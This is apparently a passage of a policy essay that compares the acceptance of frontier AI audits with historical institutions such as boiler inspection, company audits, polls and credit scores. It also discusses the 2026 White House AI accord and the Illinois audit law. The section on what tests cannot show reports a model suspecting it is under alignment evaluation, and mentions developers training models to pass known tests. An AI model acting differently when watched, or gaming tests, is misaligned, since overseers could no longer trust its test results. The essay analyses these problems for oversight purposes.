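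The American federal government relies on AI developers to give it access to their models voluntarily. According to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), a June 2026 executive order asks companies to let the government examine advanced models for a month before release, while a draft had asked for 90 days. The detailed framework for these reviews was confidential, and ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish it. A House discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, has a subtitle on independent verification, but Congress has not agreed on a bill.

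### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page accord on AI safety. The accord describes four layers of control: companies monitor their models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody announced a way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

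The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the month, according to the White House, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also promised minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have a board committee meet by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore keep its promise by signing a contract on 31 December, even if it never received a report.

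A developer could also choose almost anyone as its auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm that had helped design a company's safeguards could therefore assess them. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

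### Evaluators inside the companies

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed much stronger rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Congress would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside frontier companies, and let the government block dangerous training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.

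Evaluators inside the company could watch staff make decisions, which METR could not do when it arrived weeks after an incident. They might also notice models that the company never releases. The Hugging Face case supports this part of the plan, because an internal-only model caused most of the damage.

But people who work beside a company's staff for months may come to share their view of the company. American bank regulators have had this problem with examiners stationed at large banks. In 2014, secret recordings by Carmen Segarra, a former examiner for the New York Federal Reserve, appeared to show colleagues reluctant to challenge Goldman Sachs. Rotating the evaluators and having someone outside the company pay them would help. But METR charged OpenAI nothing and still worried about whether it would be invited back, which suggests that money is only part of the problem.

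David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Anthropic could gain from delays that also slowed its rivals. The objection is weaker against audits alone, because a $1 million audit would cost a company just above Illinois's revenue threshold about 0.2 percent of its revenue, and smaller developers would be exempt. Large companies could still gain, though less visibly, by writing the standards that auditors apply, and the accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

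Redaction is harder to solve because some secrets deserve protection. Instructions for bypassing a safeguard would help criminals, and training details are valuable to competitors. But a company can also use secrecy to hide embarrassing findings. METR's report partly addressed this by including a statement on its first page about whether OpenAI had made any important undisclosed cuts. Sending the full text to a regulator would go further by letting someone outside the company check the cuts.

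### What tests can't show

A clean test result means less than it may seem to. Suppose testers make 1,000 attempts to get dangerous instructions from a model and it refuses every time. If the model actually failed 0.3 percent of the time, the chance of such a clean run would still be

0.997^1,000 = 0.05.

The testers can therefore rule out failure rates above about 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence. If the public made a million similar requests a day, a 0.3 percent failure rate would mean about 3,000 failures a day.

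Even this calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the renamed UK AI Security Institute reported that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. This suspicion makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence, though it does not prove that the model would act worse elsewhere. Records of real use would solve this problem where more test questions would not, but companies rarely share such records.

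Auditors also lack an agreed standard. A financial auditor can compare accounts with detailed rules, but no similar rules set how much risk from an AI model is acceptable or which tests are enough. Qualified auditors are also scarce. MultiState estimated that Illinois had allowed about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise, and people who understand frontier models well enough to audit them can usually earn more by working for the developers.

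Auditors also need staff to speak freely, and a dispute at OpenAI may make this harder. In October 2026 the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a breach of trust over sensitive information. The Associated Press reported that Korbak was told the problem was the manner of communicating with METR. OpenAI denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but either way employees may become more cautious with auditors. The Illinois Act protects employees who report violations of the Act. It is less clear whether it would protect someone who told an auditor about a risky but legal practice.

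### Legal protection for auditors

An outsider without a contract also faces risks from the company. Developers' terms of service often forbid the attacks that safety testers use, so a company could close a researcher's account or even sue. In 2024, more than 300 researchers and others signed an open letter asking AI companies for a "safe harbor", a promise not to punish good-faith testing. Brundage and colleagues support such protection for auditors too, if they follow accepted practices and remain liable for careless work.

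Auditors hired by a developer have permission to test, but could still be sued on the claim that a harsh report was false. Qualified privilege protected credit agencies' confidential answers but not their printed ratings, so it might cover an auditor's private report to a board or regulator. It might not cover a published report, but Illinois partly avoids that problem by requiring the developer to publish the audit.

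### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has tried compulsory audits of a simpler kind of AI. Its Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores or screens job applicants. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

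The main calculation, the impact ratio, is simple. If a tool selects 40 percent of male applicants and 30 percent of female applicants, the ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. Federal guidelines on hiring treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law only requires the employer to publish the ratio.

Few employers appear to have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18, or 4.6 percent, and notices to applicants from 13. An outsider can't tell whether the other employers broke the law, because the law applies only if a tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its software does.

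The city did little to check compliance. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The city relied mainly on complaints, but when the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to its hotline, three quarters did not reach the right department.

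Illinois has avoided the worst of these problems. Only a handful of companies are large enough for its law to cover, everyone knows who they are, and the state receives each report directly. But auditors in Illinois will have to judge whether a company's safety controls are adequate, while those in New York City had a formula to apply. Illinois could also repeat the city's mistake if its attorney general only checks that a report has arrived.

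### What insurers ask for

Insurers could demand audits without any new law, as boiler insurers demanded inspections, but many have tried to avoid AI risks instead. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from some policies. AIG said it had no plans yet to use the exclusions. Standard wording for excluding generative AI from general business policies became available in January 2026.

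One reason is that a single flaw can harm many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses for $1 million each, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of a serious AI failure in a year. The expected cost is

10,000 × 0.001 × $1 million = $10 million.

If the failures are independent, the insurer will pay for about ten failures a year and can price for that. But if every business uses the same model and the failures all happen together, the insurer will pay nothing in most years and owe $10 billion about once in a thousand years. The expected cost is the same, but few insurers could survive paying it all at once. Boiler insurers faced less of this risk because boilers rarely exploded in thousands of factories on the same day.

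Some specialist insurers do use audits to decide what to cover. The AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) has written a standard for AI agents. Desai reports that AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' association, now jointly offer a certification that combines a conventional review of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests. The certification helps businesses that use AI agents but does not include a review of how frontier developers train their models. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers could offer better terms to businesses that choose audited models, which would put indirect pressure on developers. They also want governments to settle insurers' requests for exclusions quickly, since a developer has little reason to buy an audit for insurance purposes if it doesn't know what the policy will cover.

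### The five dates

| | Outside tests of frontier models | Full audits of frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| First operation | 2022, GPT-4 | |
| Demonstrated usefulness | 2025, the flaws in ChatGPT Agent | |
| Legal recognition | Never illegal | 2026, the Illinois Act |
| Official reliance | | |
| Social acceptance | | |

The 2025 date favors the testers because, although they found serious flaws that OpenAI had missed, nobody has compared many tested and untested models to see which group caused more harm.

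The entry for official reliance is blank for audits because no developer has to comply with Illinois's requirement until 2028. It is blank for tests because neither the United States nor the European Union requires a frontier model to pass an outside test before release. If Illinois keeps to its timetable, it may require full audits before anyone has shown that they work, as Britain did in 1844.

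## What sped up acceptance and what slowed it

Governments have often required auditors and inspectors before anyone had shown that they worked, but have rarely done this with forecasts. Illinois will do the same with full audits if it starts requiring them in 2028 before anyone has shown that they work. The table below lists all the cases, with both lags given in years from demonstrated usefulness.

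| Institution | First operation | Demonstrated usefulness | Legal recognition | Official reliance | Social acceptance | Lag to recognition | Lag to reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life insurance, Britain | 1706 | 1776 | 1774 | 1808 | c. 1850 | −2 | 32 |
| Life insurance, France | 1788 | 1776 | 1788 | 1850 | c. 1900 | 12 | 74 |
| Life insurance, US | 1812 | 1776 | 1812 | 1858 | c. 1890 | 36 | 82 |
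| Commodity futures, US | 1865 | 1900 | 1905 | 1922 | After 1964 | 5 | 22 |
| Mercantile credit reports, US | 1841 | 1851 | 1868 | No clear date | c. 1890 | 17 | |
| Consumer credit scores, US | 1958 | 1964 | 1977 | 1995 | c. 2000 | 13 | 31 |
| Published polls, US | 1935 | 1936 | Never illegal | c. 1942 | c. 1960 | | 6 |
| Surveys in court, US | 1928 | 1936 | 1963 | 1963 | c. 1990 | 27 | 27 |
| Census sampling, US | 1940 | 1937 | 1957 | 1940 | c. 1960 | 20 | 3 |
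| Event contracts, US | 1988 | 2008 | 2024 | Open | Open | 16 | |
| Company audits, Britain | 1844 | 1878 | 1844 | 1844 | c. 1890 | −34 | −34 |
| Company audits, US | c. 1890 | 1878 | 1933 | 1933 | c. 1930 | 55 | 55 |
| Steamboat boiler inspection, US | 1838 | c. 1855 | 1838 | 1838 | c. 1920 | −17 | −17 |
| Factory boiler inspection, US | 1866 | c. 1855 | Never illegal | 1907 | c. 1920 | | 52 |
| Bond ratings, US | 1909 | 1958 | Never illegal | 1936 | c. 1930 | | −22 |
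| Product testing by UL, US | 1894 | No clear date | Never illegal | 1971 | c. 1920 | | |
| Outside tests of AI models | 2022 | 2025 | Never illegal | Open | Open | | |
| Full audits of AI developers | Open | Open | 2026 | Open | Open | | |

### How long the lags were

The twelve lags to legal recognition range from −34 to 55 years, with a median of 14.5 years. The thirteen lags to official reliance range from −34 to 82 years, with a median of 27 years. Several of the usefulness dates could reasonably be earlier or later, and moving them changes the medians as follows.

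| Usefulness dates | Median lag to recognition | Median lag to reliance |
|---|---|---|
| As in the main table | 14.5 | 27 |
| Earlier dates for futures (1877) and credit scores (1941) | 18.5 | 32 |
| Later dates for American life insurance (1868) and court surveys (1949) | 12.5 | 14 |

The median lag for legal recognition is fairly stable, even though the lags for individual cases can change greatly. The lag for American life insurance falls from 36 years to −56 if only American evidence counts. Dating the usefulness of election betting from 1924 would lengthen the lag for event contracts from 16 years to 100 but raise the median only to 15. The median for official reliance is much less stable, so "between one and three decades" is about as precise as the estimate can be.

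Both medians are probably too low, because they leave out unfinished waits. Event contracts have gone 18 years without official reliance.

They also hide a large difference between two groups of institutions. Officials relied on life tables, futures markets, credit scores, polls and surveys only after there was evidence that they worked, in all eight such cases with a lag to reliance. In the other five, an outsider judges a company or a machine, and in three of those the state acted before the evidence existed. The two exceptions are American company audits, whose usefulness date comes from a British bank failure, and factory boiler inspection, whose date comes from American steamboats.

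A likely reason is that officials face different risks in the two cases. An official who relies on a forecast has to defend it when it turns out wrong. An official who orders an inspection is responding to a complaint that nobody was watching, and can point to the order to show they acted.

### Do disasters bring mandates?

People make that complaint most forcefully after a disaster. Brundage and colleagues write that many industries introduced rigorous outside oversight only after serious incidents forced them to. One of their examples is the American drug law that Congress passed in 1938, the year after a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) calls this kind of claim commonplace among scholars of regulation. In the usual version, a dramatic event stirs up the public and elected officials respond with new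 rules.

The cases here partly support it. Of the thirteen official-reliance dates with a lag, six came after a disaster, a fraud or a slump: steamboat inspection, factory boiler inspection, British and American company audits, futures regulation and bond ratings. All six put a business under some kind of examination or control. In six others, officials or judges began using a table, a score or a survey because it helped them do their work. The last is the Massachusetts reserve law of 1858, which Elizur Wright won through persuasion and arithmetic.

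But when disasters are frequent, a law's timing alone does little to show that a disaster prompted it. According to *Steamboat Act of 1852*, seven steamboats exploded in the eight months before that law, or about one every five weeks, so a law passed at almost any point in those months would have come soon after a disaster. A fairer test has to include disasters that no law followed.

British factory boilers provide the best example. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* reports that explosions killed 486 people in the 1850s and 710 in the 1860s. One explosion in 1862 killed 29. Between 1863 and 1868, boilers killed 390 people and railway accidents killed 244 passengers, yet the government investigated railway accidents and left boiler explosions to coroners, whose juries knew little about engineering and nearly always returned a verdict of accidental death.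 The Home Office and the Board of Trade each argued that boilers were the other's responsibility.

A parliamentary committee rejected compulsory boiler inspection in 1871. Hansard records the minister James Bryce repeating one of its reasons in 1895, that periodic inspection could not have removed the causes of a great number of explosions. About one boiler in 2,000 was still exploding every year, the same proportion as in 1871. Parliament had instead settled for better inquiries after each explosion, under the *Boiler Explosions Act 1882* (Irish Statute Book). A 1921 letter to The Times, mentioned in Grace's Guide's *Association for the Prevention of Steam Boiler Explosions*, credited an association of Manchester boiler owners with designing the Act and held it up as an example of collecting data instead of panicking.

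The British explosions were scattered, and most of the victims were workers. American steamboat explosions could kill a hundred passengers at once, but even these did not reliably lead to laws. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* describes a bill that failed after an explosion on the *Aetna* killed 13 people in New York harbour in 1824. Another bill, which would have required federally funded inspections, failed after an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 in 1830. The government paid for experiments on boilers instead.

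The difference in 1838 was that the Senate had already passed a bill when the *Moselle* blew up that April. The 1938 drug law has a similar history. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine 1981) reports that most of the arguments over it were settled by 1937 but Congress had stalled, and the deaths hastened the final vote. Disasters seem to speed acceptance mainly by forcing a decision on an existing proposal. Where no proposal is ready, or nobody in government is responsible for the problem, the results are unpredictable. *Policy Shock* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues 2017) finds that governments have answered crises in offshore oil, nuclear power and finance with anything from cosmetic gestures to tighter standards.

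Some mandates did not need a disaster to pass. Brundage and colleagues themselves mention the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which aviation industry leaders supported because they thought aircraft could not reach their commercial potential without federal safety standards. Stricter aviation rules came only after accidents, including a 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon. Illinois also required AI audits before any AI accident on the scale of the *Moselle*. The White House accord fits the disaster account better because it came about two months after the Hugging Face break-in, though the timing does not prove that the break-in caused it.

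The claim is too strong for first mandates but fits later reforms better. Steamboat inspection got fixed standards after a series of explosions, and American auditors got an inspector after the Enron scandal.

### Buyers, track records and official use

A powerful private buyer can make an institution commonplace without help from the law. By 1926 most companies on the New York Stock Exchange were buying audits, and fire insurers relied on UL's label for decades. But private demand may make legislation seem unnecessary. Of the institutions in the table, American company audits took the longest to gain legal recognition, and UL operated for 77 years before federal safety rules began requiring some equipment to be approved by UL or a rival.

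Buyers matter more to acceptance when they can set terms for everyone else. Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae could do that in 1995 because lenders needed to sell them loans. The wholesalers who subscribed to Dun's credit reports had no such power over judges, and their subscriptions did not win the printed ratings legal protection.

A public record of correct forecasts attracts users but has seldom won legal permission. Officials were using polls about six years after the 1936 election made Gallup famous. By 2012 the Iowa market had a much longer record than Gallup had when officials started using polls, but the CFTC still refused to allow election contracts because its test was whether anyone could use them for hedging. Kalshi later won on the meaning of a statute, not on the accuracy of its forecasts, and the *Christie* decision on futures did not depend on the accuracy of futures prices either.

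Gallup also benefited from a contest that anyone could follow. Inspectors rarely get one, and their successes are harder to interpret. Grace's Guide notes that in 1896 only one of the 44 boiler explosions recorded by the Manchester association happened in a member's boiler. How good that record was depends on what share of the country's boilers the members owned. At the average rate, they would have had about 11 of the 44 explosions if they owned a quarter of the boilers, but only about one if they owned 2 percent.

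Official use came before social acceptance in eleven of the fourteen cases where both dates are known. This fits the idea that a government makes an institution respectable by using it, although the dates for social acceptance are rough. The gap between the two was sometimes very long. Official use can also protect a bad version of an institution, as it did with the mortality table behind Britain's annuities and with bond ratings.

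### Respectable and disreputable versions

Institutions that looked like gambling gained acceptance most reliably when there was a clear legal distinction between them and a disreputable lookalike. The rule of insurable interest established that distinction for life insurance, and the Chicago Board of Trade's campaign against bucket shops established it for futures. Kalshi blurred the distinction by moving into sports, and its legal position became much weaker.

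France is the main counterexample. Banning some uses of an institution helps it gain acceptance only if those uses are what critics object to. French jurists such as Pothier objected to putting any price on a life, so a ban on life insurance policies taken out as bets would not have satisfied them.

Institutions sometimes set their own rules before the law did, and such self-regulation gives legislators rules to copy. The Equitable required an insurable interest twelve years before Parliament did, and American engineers wrote a boiler code that states later adopted.

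Self-regulation seems to help a new institution gain acceptance sooner but delay the first independent check on it. *In Numbers We Trust*, a review by Jerome Ravetz in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes how accountants and actuaries in Victorian England fended off standard accounting rules for insurers despite serious scandals. They argued that the state should trust their professional skill and that too much openness would needlessly alarm the public. American auditors had no outside inspector for 69 years after audits became compulsory.

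### Moral offence and organised losers

In *How Limit "Gambling"?*, Hanson blames a coalition of "bootleggers and baptists" for keeping new betting markets illegal. The baptists disapprove of gambling, while the bootleggers already make money by trading against gamblers and gain if those customers have nowhere else to go.

A broader version of this idea fits several of the bans. German landowners in the 1890s attacked grain futures as speculation. Some large American onion dealers wanted to keep trading in private. Kalshi's opponents today include states that tax its competitors. But organised groups that stood to lose did most of their damage after an institution had grown large enough to threaten them, so they explain reversals better than the first delay. The merchants whom Dun's reports harmed were too scattered to organise and mostly sued one at a time.

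Those who lose from a new institution may also disagree with each other. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* reports that steamboat owners on the east coast tended to oppose the 1852 law, while owners on the western rivers wanted a new inspection system, partly so the government would pay for it.

Moral objections can stop an institution even without opposition from business rivals, and they are most dangerous before people depend on it. The Pentagon cancelled its Policy Analysis Market one day after two senators attacked it. The market had no users yet, so nobody lost anything. American life insurance provoked similar disgust, as Zelizer emphasises, but insurers had charters and courts enforced their policies. The disgust may have put off customers for a generation, but it did not make life insurance illegal.

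### Two theories: Porter and Power

The historian Theodore Porter offered a broader explanation in his 1995 book *Trust in Numbers*, arguing that officials adopt numerical rules when outsiders distrust their judgement. On his UCLA page, he links the appeal of systematic calculation to public "distrust of elites", which extends to some degree to experts. On this view, bureaucrats under attack like a formula because it makes their decisions look impersonal, which they need less when they are trusted.

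This predicts that numbers will spread fastest where officials are weakest. The 1977 scoring rule fits this prediction well, because scorecards helped lenders answer accusations of prejudice. The Victorian actuaries fit it too, because they were trusted enough to keep relying on their own judgement. Ravetz contrasts their informal British style with the open, quantitative and adversarial American one.

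His review also shows that numbers may not settle a dispute. To appear impartial, the US Army Corps of Engineers calculated the costs and benefits of its water projects. During the New Deal it fought the Bureau of Reclamation, whose calculations reflected a different mandate, and such disputes led agencies to develop increasingly elaborate methods.

Porter's theory explains event contracts less well. American officials rejected them in 2003 and again in 2012, even though a market price is about as impersonal as a number can be. Numbers protect officials from charges of bias but do little to protect them from the charge of running a betting parlour.

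Michael Power, a British accounting professor, argues that audits can spread without proof that they work. People find it reassuring that someone has checked, and it is hard to say what a successful audit would look like, so a lack of evidence does little to slow them. *There is no such thing as audit society*, Maltby's critical reading of Power's 1994 paper, begins by acknowledging that paper's extraordinary success. Power's phrases "audit society" and "audit explosion" spread well beyond accounting.

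Power's theory predicts that governments will require audits before there is evidence that they work, and will often respond to a failed audit by ordering more auditing. The negative lags for British audits, steamboat inspection and bond ratings support the first prediction. The stricter rules that followed the collapses of the City of Glasgow Bank and Enron support the second. But a strong version of the theory, in which nothing can discredit an audit, is wrong. Britain made audits voluntary in 1856 because its first attempt at requiring them had worked badly, and in 2010 Congress told regulators to stop relying on bond ratings.

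Porter's theory suggests that officials will want a score or a pass mark for AI models, because a regulator who blocks a model on an auditor's opinion will face an expensive legal fight. Power's theory suggests that they will accept a report that someone has reviewed the company's procedures. Illinois's law is closer to Power's prediction so far, because it mostly tests companies against their own plans.

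Numerical standards would have their own problems. Porter warns that "creative, self-interested deception" often undermines simple numbers, and a developer that knows which test counts can train its model to do well on that test.

### Was the delay deserved?

Many of these institutions were flawed when the authorities first refused them. The Equitable's method was untested in 1761, and the survey that a court refused in 1928 was badly designed. Credit bureaus kept gossip in their files, and the Chicago exchange rarely punished manipulation. Slow courts and legislatures may have protected the public from these flaws.

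The argument is convincing when the authorities objected to the actual defect, as in the 1774 Act, which targeted gambling on strangers' lives and left ordinary policies alone. It is much less convincing when their objection would have applied even to a perfect version of the institution, as when courts applied the hearsay rule to surveys or the French objected that life insurance put a price on a life.

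The lag for court surveys lasted 27 years, from 1936 to 1963. The 13 years before pollsters began testing probability sampling were arguably justified, but the other 14 are harder to defend. This split is rough, and nobody could make it precisely for every case, but it suggests that a good part of the typical lag was reasonable caution, and that the rest came from rules that had little to do with quality.

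Time alone also did not improve institutions. Pollsters changed their methods after 1948 because clients were angry, and credit bureaus changed their files because Congress made them. People can also accept an institution too early, and with audits this has been the more common mistake. Britain trusted a weak version in 1844 and then took decades to repair it.

### How AI auditing compares

AI auditing resembles the older audits and inspections in several ways. The company usually pays for the examination or controls the access. The first law leaves the standard largely to the company, much as the steamboat law of 1838 left it to each inspector. There are also friendly auditors who approve whatever the client has done, and the White House accord does not yet provide a way to tell them from reputable ones.

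People don't generally consider it immoral to audit a software company, so AI auditors have avoided the moral objection that stopped the Pentagon's prediction market. Some of the companies they would examine are asking for audits, as aviation leaders asked for regulation in 1926, and for a similar reason. Brundage and colleagues point out that an accident like the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant can set back a whole industry, including its safer companies.

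The greatest difference between AI auditing and these earlier institutions is how quickly the thing being audited changes. Company accounts describe a year that has ended, and a boiler that passes inspection in March is much the same in September. An AI developer may change its models, safeguards and tools many times between two yearly audits. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. They would combine occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions, with extra reviews after major releases and automated monitoring in between. Accountants and boiler inspectors did not have to build a comparable system before their work could be useful.

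AI auditors will also have very few clients. Dun had thousands of subscribers and could annoy one without risking much income, but an AI audit firm with three equally large clients would lose a third of its income if one left. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and the German payments company Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients. They suggest waiting periods before people move between auditing and the AI industry, and standard contract terms that would make it harder for a company to shop for a lenient auditor. One advantage of having so few clients is that a regulator could read every report.

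It also makes it very hard to show that audits prevent harm. By Bryce's figures, Britain in 1895 had at least 150,000 boilers and therefore about 75 explosions a year. Chance alone would typically move that number by about 9 in either direction. If compulsory inspection had halved the risk, explosions would have fallen to about 38, and the drop would have been clear within a year or two.

Now suppose that six AI developers each have a 5 percent chance of a serious accident in any year, and that audits halve it. Over ten years the expected number of accidents falls from

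6 × 10 × 0.05 = 3

to 1.5. But even without audits there is about a 19 percent chance of seeing no more than one accident in those ten years. A quiet decade would be weak evidence that auditing worked, and two accidents would be weak evidence that it had failed. The public might not see it that way. Financial auditors have long complained of an "expectations gap", because people assume that a clean audit rules out fraud when auditors promise much less. One bad accident at a company that had just passed its audit could do AI auditing the kind of damage that 1948 did to polling.

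Near misses would help, since they are much more common than disasters and aviation already treats them as warnings. Comparing the City of Glasgow Bank's own figures with those of outside accountants showed the value of British company audits, and AI auditors could make a similar comparison. An auditor and a developer could each write down their estimate of a model's risks before seeing the other's, and later events and further tests could show whose was closer. This comparison needs only one company and can be made without waiting for an accident.
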